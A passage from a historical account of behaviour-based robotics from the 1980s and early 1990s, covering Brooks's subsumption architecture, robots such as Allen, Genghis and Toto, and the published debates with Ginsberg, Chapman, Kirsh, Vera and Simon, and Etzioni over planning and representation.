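| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust plans accordingly |

Brooks first built a complete controller for level 0, from sensors to motors, and then added a layer for each further level. Shakey's box-pushing belongs at level 6, while avoiding a moving person, which the builders of Shakey, the Cart and Hilare had put off, belongs at level 0.

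The list still includes planning. Brooks also conceded that a single layer might, to some extent, need the traditional division into perception, modelling and planning, though only for that layer's own task. Gat therefore reads the 1986 paper as presenting the new design, at least ostensibly, as an extension compatible with the old one. Two of Brooks's starting assumptions also support that reading, namely that map making is "of crucial importance" and that a robot must model the world in three dimensions.

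The layers he built were more radical than these statements, because they contained no small-scale version of the old chain. He openly rejected plans and symbols only later. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that once a system's representations are grounded in the physical world, the need for traditional symbolic ones "soon fades entirely". In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), he called complete internal models of the world impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

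### State machines, wires and suppression

Brooks named his design the subsumption architecture, because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one. Each layer consists of small modules, and each module is a finite state machine: a device that is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks's modules also had timers and could store a few values. None of those he had written by 1986 needed more than sixteen states. In each state, a module does one of four things:

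- It sends a message computed from its inputs and stored values.
- It changes a stored value.
- It tests a condition and goes to one of two other states.
- It waits for a message to arrive or a timer to run out.

The Avoid module, for instance, waits until it has received both a force and a heading. It combines them, sends a command to the motors if the result is above a threshold, and goes back to waiting.

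Messages travel between modules along one-way connections that Brooks called wires, although on his first robot they existed only in software. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites one that the module has not yet read. The modules have no shared memory or common clock, and they do not acknowledge messages. Brooks remarked that messages got lost quite often. A lost message would ruin a program that sends a plan step by step, but a lost distance reading does little harm because another soon follows. In the 1985 code, the module that reads the range sensors produces a new set of readings every second.

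A higher layer can take control by suppression or inhibition. In suppression, a message from the higher layer replaces the usual messages at a module's input for a set time. Inhibition blocks messages at a module's output without replacing them. The set time was 1.5 seconds for one suppressing connection in the 1985 code, and 20 seconds for the corresponding one in the 1986 paper. When the period was long, the lower module stayed cut off until the time was up, even if the higher one had nothing more to send. Later robots used a method that Jonathan Connell, also at MIT, had worked out by 1988. Each suppressing message lasted only two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages and lost control within about a tenth of a second of stopping.

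Brooks's rule was to debug each layer thoroughly and then never alter it. A new layer can read the signals of the layers below and override some of them, but the older modules keep running. If the new layer fails to produce a result in time, the robot falls back on simpler behaviour that still makes sense. This protects the robot when a higher layer stops sending signals, but not when it sends bad commands, because a suppressed module cannot override them.

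The rule was hard to keep in practice. In the 1985 memo, Brooks was unhappy that the motor module at level 0 had a status output that only level 2 used, so whoever wrote level 0 had to know in advance what level 2 would need. In the same version, level 2 began each move towards a goal by blocking the lower layers' commands for about two seconds, during which the robot could not avoid an approaching object. The 1986 design dropped this step. Gat notes that the architecture has no mechanism to enforce or even support the layering method, so following it depends on the programmer's discipline.

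### Allen

Allen, the first robot to use the architecture, was a cylinder about 43 cm across and 76 cm high. A ring of twelve sonars measured distances by timing echoes, and two cameras sat on a tilting head. Like Shakey, Allen relied on a computer elsewhere, a Lisp machine that simulated the network of modules and exchanged data with the robot by radio. Shakey's rooms had been prepared for it, but Allen moved through a cluttered laboratory and a machine room as they were.

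The first module in the avoid layer turns the twelve echoes into a list of distances and directions around the robot, a kind of map that the next reading replaces. A module named Collide uses this map to stop the robot if something is directly in front of it. Separately, Feelforce treats each detected point as if it pushed the robot away with a force of 1/*d*², where *d* is the distance, and adds up the pushes. The Runaway module passes the total to the motors if it is large enough.

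Suppose one obstacle is 1 m ahead of the robot and another is 0.5 m to its left. The forces are

`obstacle ahead: 1 / 1² = 1, pushing backwards`

`obstacle on the left: 1 / 0.5² = 4, pushing to the right`

`total: √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.1`

The total force points arctan(1/4), or 14 degrees, behind a line straight out to the right. Allen's wheels always point the way its body faces, so it turns 104 degrees to the right and rolls forward. After half a metre, the obstacles are about 1.2 m and 1 m away and the total force has dropped to 1.5. If Runaway's threshold is 3 in these units, Runaway sends no further command and the robot stays where it is.

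The simulated robot of 1985 used the fifth power of the distance, whereas the physical one used the square. With the fifth power, the forces in this example would be 1 and 32, and the robot would turn 92 degrees. Brooks found that the avoid layer worked with a wide range of force functions and with very roughly calibrated sonars. This may be because even a very different formula changes the direction by only 12 degrees here, and the robot can correct its direction after the next reading. Brooks noted that adding the forces gives the local direction of a path that Oussama Khatib had shown how to compute in 1983.

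The wander layer adds a random heading about every ten seconds. Its Avoid module treats this heading as a force and adds it to the pushes from the obstacles. In the same example, a heading straight ahead with a strength of 2 turns the backward push of 1 into a forward push of 1. The robot then moves at 76 degrees to the right of straight ahead, still clear of the obstacle on its left. Avoid's command suppresses the one from Runaway, whose force it already includes. Collide runs as before and can still stop the robot.

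When Allen has stood idle for a few seconds, the explore layer pauses the wandering and looks for a corridor of free space. Brooks intended to use the cameras for this, but the vision program was unfinished, so Allen used a sonar routine that usually picked the most distant point in the room. A module named Pathplan then replaces the random headings sent to Avoid with headings towards that point. Avoid may change these headings to steer around an obstacle, so Pathplan uses measurements of the wheels' movement to work out how far the robot still has to go. These measurements do not detect wheel slip, so Allen stopped near its goals rather than exactly on them.

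Sometimes a false sonar reading placed the goal behind a wall, and the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out. With a pull of 2, for instance, a wall directly ahead balances it at a distance of 0.71 m. Allen stood still there until its explore layer detected that the robot was idle and chose another corridor. Allen then gave up the goal, whereas a planner with a map could have looked for a door.

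With only the avoid layer running, Allen settled in an open space and moved away when someone approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With all three layers running, it went around people who walked in front of it and still reached its original goal, even if it had to squeeze between obstacles.

Brooks reported few measurements of Allen's performance. He wrote that the robot had wandered for a few hours and had gone a number of hours without hitting anything, and added that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". He did not give the number of trials, the speeds or the distances, and he did not compare Allen's controller with another on the same robot. In 1991 he complained that researchers in robotics and AI rarely ran controlled experiments and mostly offered demonstrations, a description that also fits his work on Allen. The demonstration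 was still an advance in that people could walk around the room while the robot worked. Gat recalls subsumption robots "zipping around the lab like R2D2" while robots with planners were still computing.

### Following without a plan

By 1990, Brooks's group had ten robots. One of them, Herbert, was built to collect soda cans from people's offices. Others were built to test how little computing the approach needed. Tom and Jerry were toy cars with four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was within a certain range. Their entire three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates and could run at a few hundred clock cycles per second.

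Tom and Jerry's top layer made each car drive towards anything that moved. The lowest layer stopped the car when something ahead was too close. Together, the two layers made the car follow its target at a short distance, though no module contained an instruction to keep a distance. Brooks attached great importance to cases like this, where parts without goals produce behaviour that appears to have one.

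The group used a similar combination for vision. One routine tracked a patch of the camera image and often lost it. A second routine looked for motion and produced many false reports, especially when the robot was moving. The control program switched to whichever routine was working, and the robot followed a black trash can on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor and a pink plastic flamingo. Brooks called the result reliable but gave no success rate. The program had no description of any of these objects, so it could follow all of them but could not have picked out a particular one on request.

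### Genghis

Walking is a harder test for a controller without a central model, because several legs have to act together. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a six-legged robot, Genghis, that weighed about a kilogram and was 35 cm long. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to raise and lower it. Four small onboard processors ran the whole program, using about one kilobyte of working memory and ten kilobytes of program storage.

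The final network had 57 state machines, most of them in six identical sets, one for each leg. Brooks added the machines in eight stages and could switch off those from later stages to run an earlier version of the robot. He gives the totals of 32 and 57, and the other totals here follow from his account of each stage.

| Stage | What it added | Machines so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing up | Holds every motor at a set position | 12 |
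| Simple walk | Lifts and swings the legs in rhythm, without sensing the ground | 32 |
| Force balancing | Eases a leg upwards if the load on it is too high | 44 |
| Leg lifting | Raises a leg higher on its next step if it met resistance while swinging forward | 50 |
| Whiskers | Raises a front leg higher on its next step if a whisker touches an obstacle | 52 |
| Pitch stabilisation | Blocks force balancing on some legs when the body tips steeply forward or back | 54 |
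| Prowling | Lets the robot walk only when infrared sensors have just detected movement nearby | 56 |
| Steering | Shortens the backward swing of the legs on one side, so the robot turns towards the movement | 57 |

The simple walk depends on a few reflexes. When a leg is off the ground, one machine swings it forward and another pulls it down again. A single machine for the whole robot adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive, and sends every leg the same small correction to bring the sum back to zero. If three legs lift and swing forward by 15 degrees each, the sum becomes 45 degrees. The forward reflex suppresses the correction in the lifted legs, so the three legs on the ground swing back by 15 degrees each until the sum is zero. Since their feet stay in place on the floor, the body moves forward.

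One more machine controls when each leg lifts. Brooks wrote two versions, one that lifts three legs at a time every 1.2 seconds and one that lifts a single leg every 0.4 seconds, from back to front. The robot could use either gait without any change to the other machines. No part of the program computes the position of a foot or of the body. In the paper's summary, Brooks calls the networks completely decentralised, which is a slight exaggeration, since two of the 32 machines in the simple walk coordinate all the legs.

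Brooks published measurements of how far Genghis's body tipped forward and back (pitch) and from side to side (roll) as the robot walked over a single obstacle 5 cm high on a flat surface. He recorded for 12 seconds, or five full cycles of the gait. The table shows the standard deviation of the readings, a measure of how much they varied. Brooks does not state the unit.

| Version | Pitch | Roll |
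| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple walk | 3.592 | 0.624 |
| With force balancing | 2.325 | 0.451 |
| With pitch stabilisation as well | 1.921 | 0.458 |

Force balancing reduced the variation in pitch by 35% and in roll by about 28%. Pitch stabilisation brought the total reduction in pitch variation to 47% but did not change the variation in roll. It corrected a flaw in force balancing. When the robot tipped steeply, its lower legs carried most of the weight, so force balancing eased them upwards and the body sagged further. Brooks added two machines that blocked this reaction in such cases, without changing the machines that caused the problem.

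These figures are better evidence than anything Brooks reported for Allen, because they compare the same robot on the same obstacle with and without a layer. But he does not mention how many runs they come from, and gives no figures for the whiskers or for following people. In the paper the robot follows "a slow-walking person", and a year later he wrote that it followed cooperative humans.

Brooks compared the growth of the network to evolution, but he and his colleagues designed every stage by hand. He hoped this work would give hints about how to build much larger networks automatically. In 1990 he still listed building such networks automatically among the unsolved problems of his approach, along with getting more than about a dozen behaviour-producing modules to work together.

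### Toto

Neither Allen nor Genghis kept a record of the places it had been. Level 3 of Brooks's list, building a map and planning routes, seemed to need a central store of data, which his architecture lacked. Maja Matarić, who worked in the same laboratory, avoided the need for a central store on Toto, a robot with twelve sonars and a compass. As Matarić (1990) explains in *Environment learning using a distributed representation*, each place on Toto's map is a group of state machines, and all the groups run in parallel.

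Matarić describes the controller's three layers in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*. The lowest is a set of simple reflexes that together make the robot follow walls and the edges of furniture. The middle layer detects landmarks from the sonar and compass readings as the robot moves. For example, a long stretch on a steady heading with something close on both sides counts as a corridor. In the top layer, each new landmark goes to an unused group of machines, which forms a link with the group for the previous landmark. When the robot returns to a landmark, the matching group becomes active, which marks the robot's position on the map.

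A person chose a destination by pressing buttons on the robot. The group for that landmark then sent a signal to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. Suppose Toto is at landmark A and has to reach G, either through B or by a longer route through D and E. The signal from G reaches A through B first, so the robot heads for B, where it again follows the signal to the next landmark. No part of the program stores the whole route. If the way from B to G is blocked, according to Matarić, the robot detects the failure, updates the map and finds another route, in this case back through A, D and E.

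Toto therefore had a map and planned its routes, although Brooks's robots have a reputation for using neither maps nor plans. Unlike Shakey, it had no separate planner that used the map to produce a finished path. Matarić showed that the robot can find itself on the map in constant time, because all the groups compare the current landmark with their own at once. She also showed that the time to plan a path grows only in proportion to the size of the map. This is consistent with the results on how hard planning is, because finding the shortest route through a network of landmarks is also easy for conventional programs.

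The tests were more systematic than Allen's. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office. A marker on the robot's base drew its path on the floor, where one-foot-square tiles served as a measuring grid. In about a third of the trials, sonar noise kept the robot from recognising a boundary it was following as a landmark. The robot can keep moving after such an error because its wall-following reflexes do not depend on the map, but its prediction of what comes next is then wrong.

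Matarić added further behaviours to help Toto cope with such errors. One set used the landmarks already passed to predict the next one, and let the robot find its place on the map again after getting lost. Another estimated the robot's rough position from its compass headings over time, which helped it to tell two similar corridors apart. Brooks reported that both additions improved performance, and took this as a sign that the method would scale to larger problems. The architecture did not let a running program create new machines, so the map could never contain more places than the designer had provided groups for.

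### Pengi and circuits compiled from logic

Two other pairs of researchers, working somewhat independently of Brooks, also built systems that chose actions without running a planner. Brooks writes in *New Approaches to Robotics* that they too ended up with networks of simple elements that connected sensing directly to action.

Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT argued that most everyday human activity is routine and involves little planning or problem-solving. Their program Pengi played a video game in which a character has to survive among many opponents that can launch dangerous projectiles. Pengi used six markers to track things in the scene instead of building a list of all the opponents. It could place a marker on the opponent nearest its character, for example, and the marker would follow that opponent as it moved.

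A network of logic gates then chose the next action. Some gates detected relevant aspects of the situation, such as a projectile about to hit the character from the north. Others combined these signals to produce candidate actions, and a final group selected one according to fixed priorities.

STRIPS gave every object a name, such as `BOX1`, and stored facts under that name. Pengi's signals referred to things by their role in the situation, such as "the opponent closest to my character". Agre and Chapman called such descriptions deictic, after the linguistic term for words like "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on the situation. With twenty opponents on the screen, a program that uses names has to keep twenty sets of facts up to date. Pengi could use the same few gates for whichever opponent was closest.

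Pengi received the positions of the game's objects as symbols. It therefore did not have to find them in an image or deal with noisy sensors, the problem that had slowed down the early robots. Its success is evidence about choosing actions quickly, but not much evidence about perception. Brooks's account includes no scores.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked at SRI, where Shakey had been built, and kept much more of the older approach. A programmer described the robot's goals in a high-level language and specified in logic how its sensors and motors related to the world. A compiler then did the symbolic reasoning in advance and translated this description into a circuit of logic gates and delay elements, which the robot could run in real time. They used this method on a robot named Flakey in SRI's ordinary offices, close to where Shakey's special rooms had been.

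Rosenschein and Kaelbling showed that an observer can describe the robot as having beliefs and goals even though its circuit contains no logical statements such as `doorstatus(d1, open)`. Suppose one wire is on only when the door ahead is open. An observer can call that signal the robot's belief that the door is open. Suppose another wire is on only when the robot's goal is in the next room. To send the robot through the open door, the compiled circuit needs only a gate that turns on when both wires are on, so the robot reacts at once, whereas STRIPS would have had to search for a proof.

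Rosenschein and Kaelbling's programs were also provably correct. Subsumption programmers had to run the robot to find out whether a network worked, and Brooks admitted that nothing guaranteed in advance that the right behaviour would emerge. But he thought the compiler's symbolic reasoning might take too long for larger programs, and he noted that the proofs hold only if the models of the sensors and motors are accurate. For example, a sonar beam can glance off a smooth wall and never return. If the sensor model leaves this out, the circuit responds as if the way ahead were clear, and the robot drives into the wall.

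## The dispute in print and the AI winter, 1986 to 1994

From about 1986, researchers argued in print over how much systems could do without running a planner. Brooks made his case mainly in three papers: *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) and *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He had written the last of these for a workshop in 1987, and people argued about it for years before it was published. One critic submitted his reply in November 1987.

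### Brooks's premises and conclusion

The three papers contain one argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution took far longer to produce sensing and movement than to produce reasoning. Sensing and movement are therefore the hard part of intelligence.
2. A robot can look again whenever it needs to know something, so it does not need a complete internal model of its surroundings. Brooks's word for acting on the here and now in this way is situatedness.
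3. The right description of a scene depends on the task, so no general vision program can supply a central reasoner with the facts for every purpose.
4. A body exposes mistakes that a simulation hides, and a robot's internal signals mean something only because sensors and motors tie them to the world. Brooks called this embodiment.
5. Robots built on these principles already do better than robots that plan from world models.

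He concluded that researchers should start with simple but complete robots, and that they could extend these to human-level intelligence without adding a central symbolic model.

To support his evolutionary premise, Brooks dated the first single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. If the whole period were one day, humans would arrive about a minute before midnight, and writing would take up the last eighth of a second. But elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty. On the same dates, five sixths of the day passed before the first vertebrate, so most of the time went into cells and chemistry. Brooks also considered the opposite reading, that evolution sped up because symbols were the key invention, in which case AI could start with symbols and skip the rest. He answered that robots with symbolic models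 performed worse than his, an argument that depends on the robots' performance and gets little support from evolution.

Brooks's best example of using the world in place of a model is Herbert, a can-collecting robot that Connell programmed. A laser scanner found something shaped like a soda can and steered the robot until its arm was in front of the object. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal from the scanner's program that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the robot would take it and carry on as if it had found the can itself. Brooks reported that Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times and located them in tens of trials, but performed the complete task of finding a can, picking it up and bringing it back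 only once. He blamed the hardware, in which a chip worked loose from its socket at least every 15 minutes on average.

A robot can look again only at things within range of its sensors, and Herbert's starting place was usually out of sight. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after passing south through a door, with different rules depending on whether its hand was empty or holding a can. The rules worked because the programmer had designed them carefully around the route, so the program contained some of the knowledge that a map would have provided, even though Herbert had no map.

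The premise about vision is stronger. In a standard planning puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas by climbing on a box, and the planner receives a list of boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks pointed out that this list is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. A planner's designer has to choose the facts in advance, and most designers left it to somebody else to extract them from a camera image.

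Brooks's argument from embodiment makes two claims, one stronger than the other. The first is that researchers should test their ideas on real robots, which was sound advice. Brooks found that many problems that looked serious on paper, typically puzzles that seemed to need logical reasoning, rarely came up on real robots, while perception and movement turned out to be major hurdles. He admitted that a researcher can still cheat by simplifying the room. The second claim is that a body gives a robot's signals their meaning. This supports his case less, because Shakey also had a camera and motors. If the claim is true, Shakey's body could also give meaning to the statements in its model.

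Brooks wrote that Allen had done better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computing. In a footnote he added that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's. Allen could not have pushed a chosen box into a chosen room, so the comparison supports Brooks's approach only for moving among obstacles.

Brooks also drew on neurology. One patient, known as TOB, could talk about a dolphin's habitat and training when shown a picture of one, but when asked what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. The neuropsychologists who studied him concluded that the brain organises knowledge partly by the sense through which a person accesses it. Brooks took such cases as evidence that people have no central store of facts. At most, they show that intelligence doesn't require a central store, and Brooks acknowledged that neither side could yet claim that its own design was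 necessary.

Some colleagues suspected that he was overstating his position to shift opinion and that he privately expected to need a planner on top of his layers. He denied this and thought the new approach could "cover the whole story", human intelligence included. He said experiments would show whether he was right.

### Which representations he rejected

Readers of *Intelligence without representation* often took the title literally. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks said that reading was wrong. He had rejected explicit representations of goals and the representation schemes of traditional AI, in which a central model holds one symbol for each object in the world. He accepted partial models, each holding only what one layer needs for its task. His example was the robot Toto, whose map consists of active groups of state machines. By his account, the map is a representation, but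 no central program reads it or rearranges its parts.

The distinction is between data that a program can manipulate and signals that simply have an effect. STRIPS could match the statement `INROOM(BOX1, R2)` against a rule, copy it into a hypothetical future and delete it there. A message in one of Brooks's robots was a small number, usually 8 or 16 bits long and sometimes a single bit. It had no meaning apart from what the sending and receiving modules did with it, and the robot could not store it in a list or combine it with other messages into a longer statement.

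This clarification made Brooks's position easier to defend and less unusual. Most planners would have agreed that a robot can avoid a wall without a logical description of it. They disagreed with him over whether a robot could do everything else without symbols it could manipulate.

### Ginsberg's count and Chapman's blocks

A robot without a planner still needs a suitable response to every situation it meets. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed working out these responses in advance in what he called a universal plan, a function that assigns an immediate action to each possible situation. Two years later, in *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg argued that such plans would be far too large.

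With *n* yes-or-no sensors, a robot can receive 2^*n* different combinations of readings. For 30 sensors this is

`2^30 = 1,073,741,824`

or about a billion situations. Herbert happened to have 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles. Even if each of them reported only whether something was near, a complete table for Herbert would need a billion entries before anyone added the laser, the compass or the sensors on the arm. Ten more sensors would multiply the table by about a thousand.

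A circuit can be much smaller than the table it reproduces, so Ginsberg also counted circuits. Suppose the robot has to make a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to move. Two sensors give 4 situations and 2^4 = 16 possible plans, and three sensors give 8 situations and 256 plans. In general there are 2^(2^*n*) plans. Now take a circuit of *g* logic gates with two inputs each. Each gate can be one of 16 types, and each of the 2*g* gate inputs and *a* outputs of the circuit can connect to any gate or sensor. The number of such circuits is therefore at most

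`16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)`

Producing every possible plan requires at least as many circuits as plans. With 30 sensors and one output, this takes about 20 million gates. Tom and Jerry, the toy cars from Brooks's laboratory, ran on a chip with 256 gates.

In one of Ginsberg's examples, a robot has to stack nine blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form 362,880 different single stacks, and many more arrangements with several stacks. In another example, a baby keeps moving the block that the robot has just put down. A person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg doubted that anyone could foresee all this when designing a circuit. He thought the robot had to be able to stop and work out what to do.

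He objected to precomputing a response to every situation, but he accepted precomputed reactions for walking, for playing a video game as Pengi did, and even for all reasonably likely contingencies. He did not mention Brooks.

Chapman (1989) replied in the same issue of the magazine, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and useful ones are not arbitrary. The same reasoning would make both computer vision and business data processing impossible, since the number of images, for example, grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Programs for these tasks work because their inputs have structure. Pengi also kept some information from one moment to the next in its visual markers, so its actions did not depend only on its current sensor readings.

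Chapman then wrote a program, Blockhead, that solved a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of lettered blocks, using a few visual markers like Pengi's and a circuit of 152 gates:

1. Blockhead puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and then jumps it to the right until there are no more stacks. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
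2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks that one.
3. It moves a further marker to the top of whatever is standing on the chosen block. If anything is there, it puts the top block on the table and repeats this step.
4. It places the chosen block on the growing copy.
5. It moves the marker on the original stack up by one block. If it finds a block there, it returns to step 2, and if it finds empty space, it stops.

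Chapman's demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^56 different orders. Blockhead acted correctly in all of them because it ignored most of the differences between them. To clear a block, it did not need to know which blocks were on top of it.

Chapman's reply defeats the counting argument as a general proof, but his example is convenient because putting an unwanted block on the table never makes the problem harder. No block has to move more than twice, and the program never has to compare possible futures. No such simple rule would work if the task were to use as few moves as possible. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest solution to block-stacking problems is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Ginsberg had also mentioned chess, where moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely, and Chapman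 did not offer a small circuit for chess.

Blockhead did not use real perception either. Its visual system was supposed to work on images, but it read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. Chapman acknowledged this and called the program trivial, the work of one day. He also wrote that the best criticisms of Pengi were that it was limited to one domain, did not improve with practice and could not cope with some kinds of new situation. He hoped that making it able to learn skills would fix all three.

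Schoppers (1989) also answered Ginsberg, in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. Schoppers described stored reactions as a way to save time by using memory, and defended using more of it than Ginsberg would allow. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from those that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. The disagreement had narrowed to how much a designer should compute in advance, which depends on the task and the price of memory.

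Chapman wrote that many tasks require making and using plans, but that a plan should work like instructions for a competent person and specify only what is not obvious at the time. He expected little from joining a conventional planner to a reactive system, because he thought the combination had the worst features of both.

### Kirsh on tasks that need concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh wrote the reply submitted in 1987. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) took Brooks to claim that about 97% of human activity requires no concepts. By a concept Kirsh meant the ability to recognise a property in different things and combine it freely with other ideas. Someone who has the concept red understands that an apple or a tin of paint can be red, and can imagine a blue object as red. Brooks preferred to call such activity free of representations, but Kirsh thought the deeper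 question was about concepts. The wires in Brooks's robots carried signals that varied with their surroundings, so in a weak sense they already represented things.

Kirsh gave Brooks's approach a good deal of credit. His example was a jigsaw puzzle. A player does not have to think several moves ahead, because a piece that fits never spoils a later one. The player also does not need to examine the full outline of every piece, since a corner or a curve is often enough to tell two candidates apart, and trying a piece in the gap shows whether it fits. In such tasks, which include Blockhead's, what the agent can perceive at the moment is enough to choose a good action. Kirsh called them situationally determined and thought there might be far more of them than anyone had suspected.

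Other tasks depend on things that the agent cannot perceive at the moment. Kirsh listed five kinds:

- activities with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
- following advice or a recipe, which comes from someone else's point of view
- solving problems, such as making room for a new pot in a full refrigerator
- creative activities, such as conversation and music

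Making tea for guests combines both types. Pouring and stirring need only close attention to the cup. But the number of cups depends on how many guests are in another room, and a good way to arrange the tray depends on what still has to go on it and on the route to the parlour.

Kirsh also argued that a robot that finds cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny round surface has learned nothing that helps it with a coffee cup, although the two grasps may be almost the same. A program that described both objects by their shape, width and weight could apply what it knew about one to the other. Goals raise a similar difficulty. A household robot fetching a snack has to balance taste, diet, cost and appearance, and a fixed order of priority among modules cannot express these trade-offs.

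In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks answered this type of objection without naming Kirsh. People often told him that his robots could not do some task. He replied that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that his group should be free to work step by step, as symbolic AI had. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but a weaker one of the claim that the programme will never need concepts, because tasks like Kirsh's are where that claim would fail.

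Toto is a better reply to one part of the criticism. Kirsh argued that a robot cannot retrace its steps unless it can recognise an object from different sides, which seemed to require a description independent of the robot's viewpoint. Toto, built after he wrote, had no descriptions of objects, yet it returned to earlier places using sonar patterns, compass headings and links between landmarks. But a person had to choose its destination with a button, and it could not have followed advice such as "Avoid the corridor by the lifts, because the cleaners are there."

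Kirsh's argument is convincing against Brooks's strongest conclusion. When the relevant fact is neither in view nor built into the program, a robot needs some way to store it and use it when choosing what to do. It does not follow that the storage must look like a list of logical statements, and Kirsh himself thought that a system might have concepts without passing around symbols that an observer could identify. He had no measurements of how much human activity depends on concepts, and both the 97% figure and his objections to it rest on examples.

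### Vera and Simon on what counts as a symbol

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon disputed that the approach was new. In the 1970s, Simon and Allen Newell had proposed that a system can be intelligent if and only if it is a physical symbol system, one that stores and processes patterns that stand for things. In *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), Vera and Simon examined the systems that supposedly did without symbols and concluded that they used many. Pengi's signal for the opponent closest to its character stands for that opponent and leads to an action. Brooks's robots turn sensor readings into internal patterns, process these and send other patterns to the motors. All these patterns count as symbols under Vera and Simon's definition, which does not require a symbol to be a word or a logical statement.

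Agre replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. He objected that Vera and Simon translated every rival proposal into their own vocabulary, in which a mind receives inputs from a separate world, and so missed what was being proposed. Agre and Chapman had wanted to explain activity through the interaction between an agent and its surroundings. On their account, much of the organisation in Pengi's behaviour came from the game.

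Vera and Simon were right that these systems contain internal states that stand for things, but by 1991 Brooks no longer denied this, if he ever had. Their definition of a symbol is also too broad to favour any particular design. The bent metal strip in a thermostat stands for the temperature of a room and switches on the heating. If that makes the strip a symbol, an engineer can accept the symbol system hypothesis and still build Genghis. Kirsh's narrower definition, which requires that symbols combine into larger expressions whose meaning depends on their parts, still distinguishes Genghis from STRIPS.

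### Etzioni's software robots

Brooks had argued that AI research should be based on mobile robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but pointed out that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that issued commands to the UNIX operating system.

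For example, someone might ask a softbot to find a file and send it to a colleague. The softbot does not know which directory contains the file and must issue a command to find out. Other users can move or delete files while it works. STRIPS assumed complete information and a world that changed only through its own actions. Neither assumption holds here, so Etzioni's group had to study planning with incomplete information and planning that alternates with action. Physical robots face both problems too, but softbot experiments were much cheaper and required no hardware repairs.

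Etzioni's reply is effective against half of the argument from embodiment. Brooks distrusted simulations because their designers decide what can go wrong, but the designers of a softbot did not write UNIX and could not remove its surprises. The other half concerns perception. Etzioni considered the mechanics of sensing and movement peripheral to AI and was glad to avoid them, whereas Brooks considered them most of the subject. A directory listing is exact text, so success in UNIX did not show whether a planner could work from noisy sonar readings.

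Michael Coen of MIT responded in *Software agents are a testbed for other realms in Core AI*. He agreed that software agents were a good basis for AI research but rejected Etzioni's arguments for that conclusion.

### Colleagues and shared sponsors

Many of the people involved in the dispute worked in the same building, although the papers can give the impression of two hostile camps. Brooks worked on arm planning with Lozano-Pérez while he held a research post at MIT, before he joined the faculty. Both men then ran groups in the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Brooks had been a reader of Donald's thesis, and Lozano-Pérez sat on the thesis committee for Connell, who programmed Herbert to operate without a planner or a model.

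The papers' acknowledgements also thanked people on the other side of the dispute. Chapman thanked Brooks and Nilsson, a co-developer of STRIPS, for their comments on his reply, and thanked Ginsberg for the opportunity to write it. Ginsberg thanked Kaelbling, Rosenschein and Schoppers, whose work he was criticising. Kirsh thanked Pattie Maes, who had also encouraged Brooks to write *Elephants Don't Play Chess*.

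Brooks and Lozano-Pérez also both received money from the Office of Naval Research, the System Development Foundation (a private charity) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for Shakey under an earlier name. If the AI winter had cut off this funding, it would have hurt both groups.

### The cuts of the 1970s

AI had been through a period of cuts before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had largely failed to achieve what its founders had promised. He especially criticised robot building, and he stressed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth of a search as a problem gets larger. The council then withdrew most of its support for AI, and only a few British universities continued substantial research in the field. In the United States, Congress had pressed the Defense Department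 since 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. The department's research agency stopped funding Shakey in 1972 and reduced its spending on AI over the next few years.

People who remembered these cuts coined the phrase "AI winter". Marvin Minsky, Roger Schank and others warned at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that businesses expected too much of AI and that another collapse would follow.

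### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

The businesses had mostly bought expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules supplied by specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to choose the components for its customers' computers, and reported saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, specialised computers that could cost more than $50,000 each. Two of the manufacturers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., had grown out of the MIT AI Laboratory.

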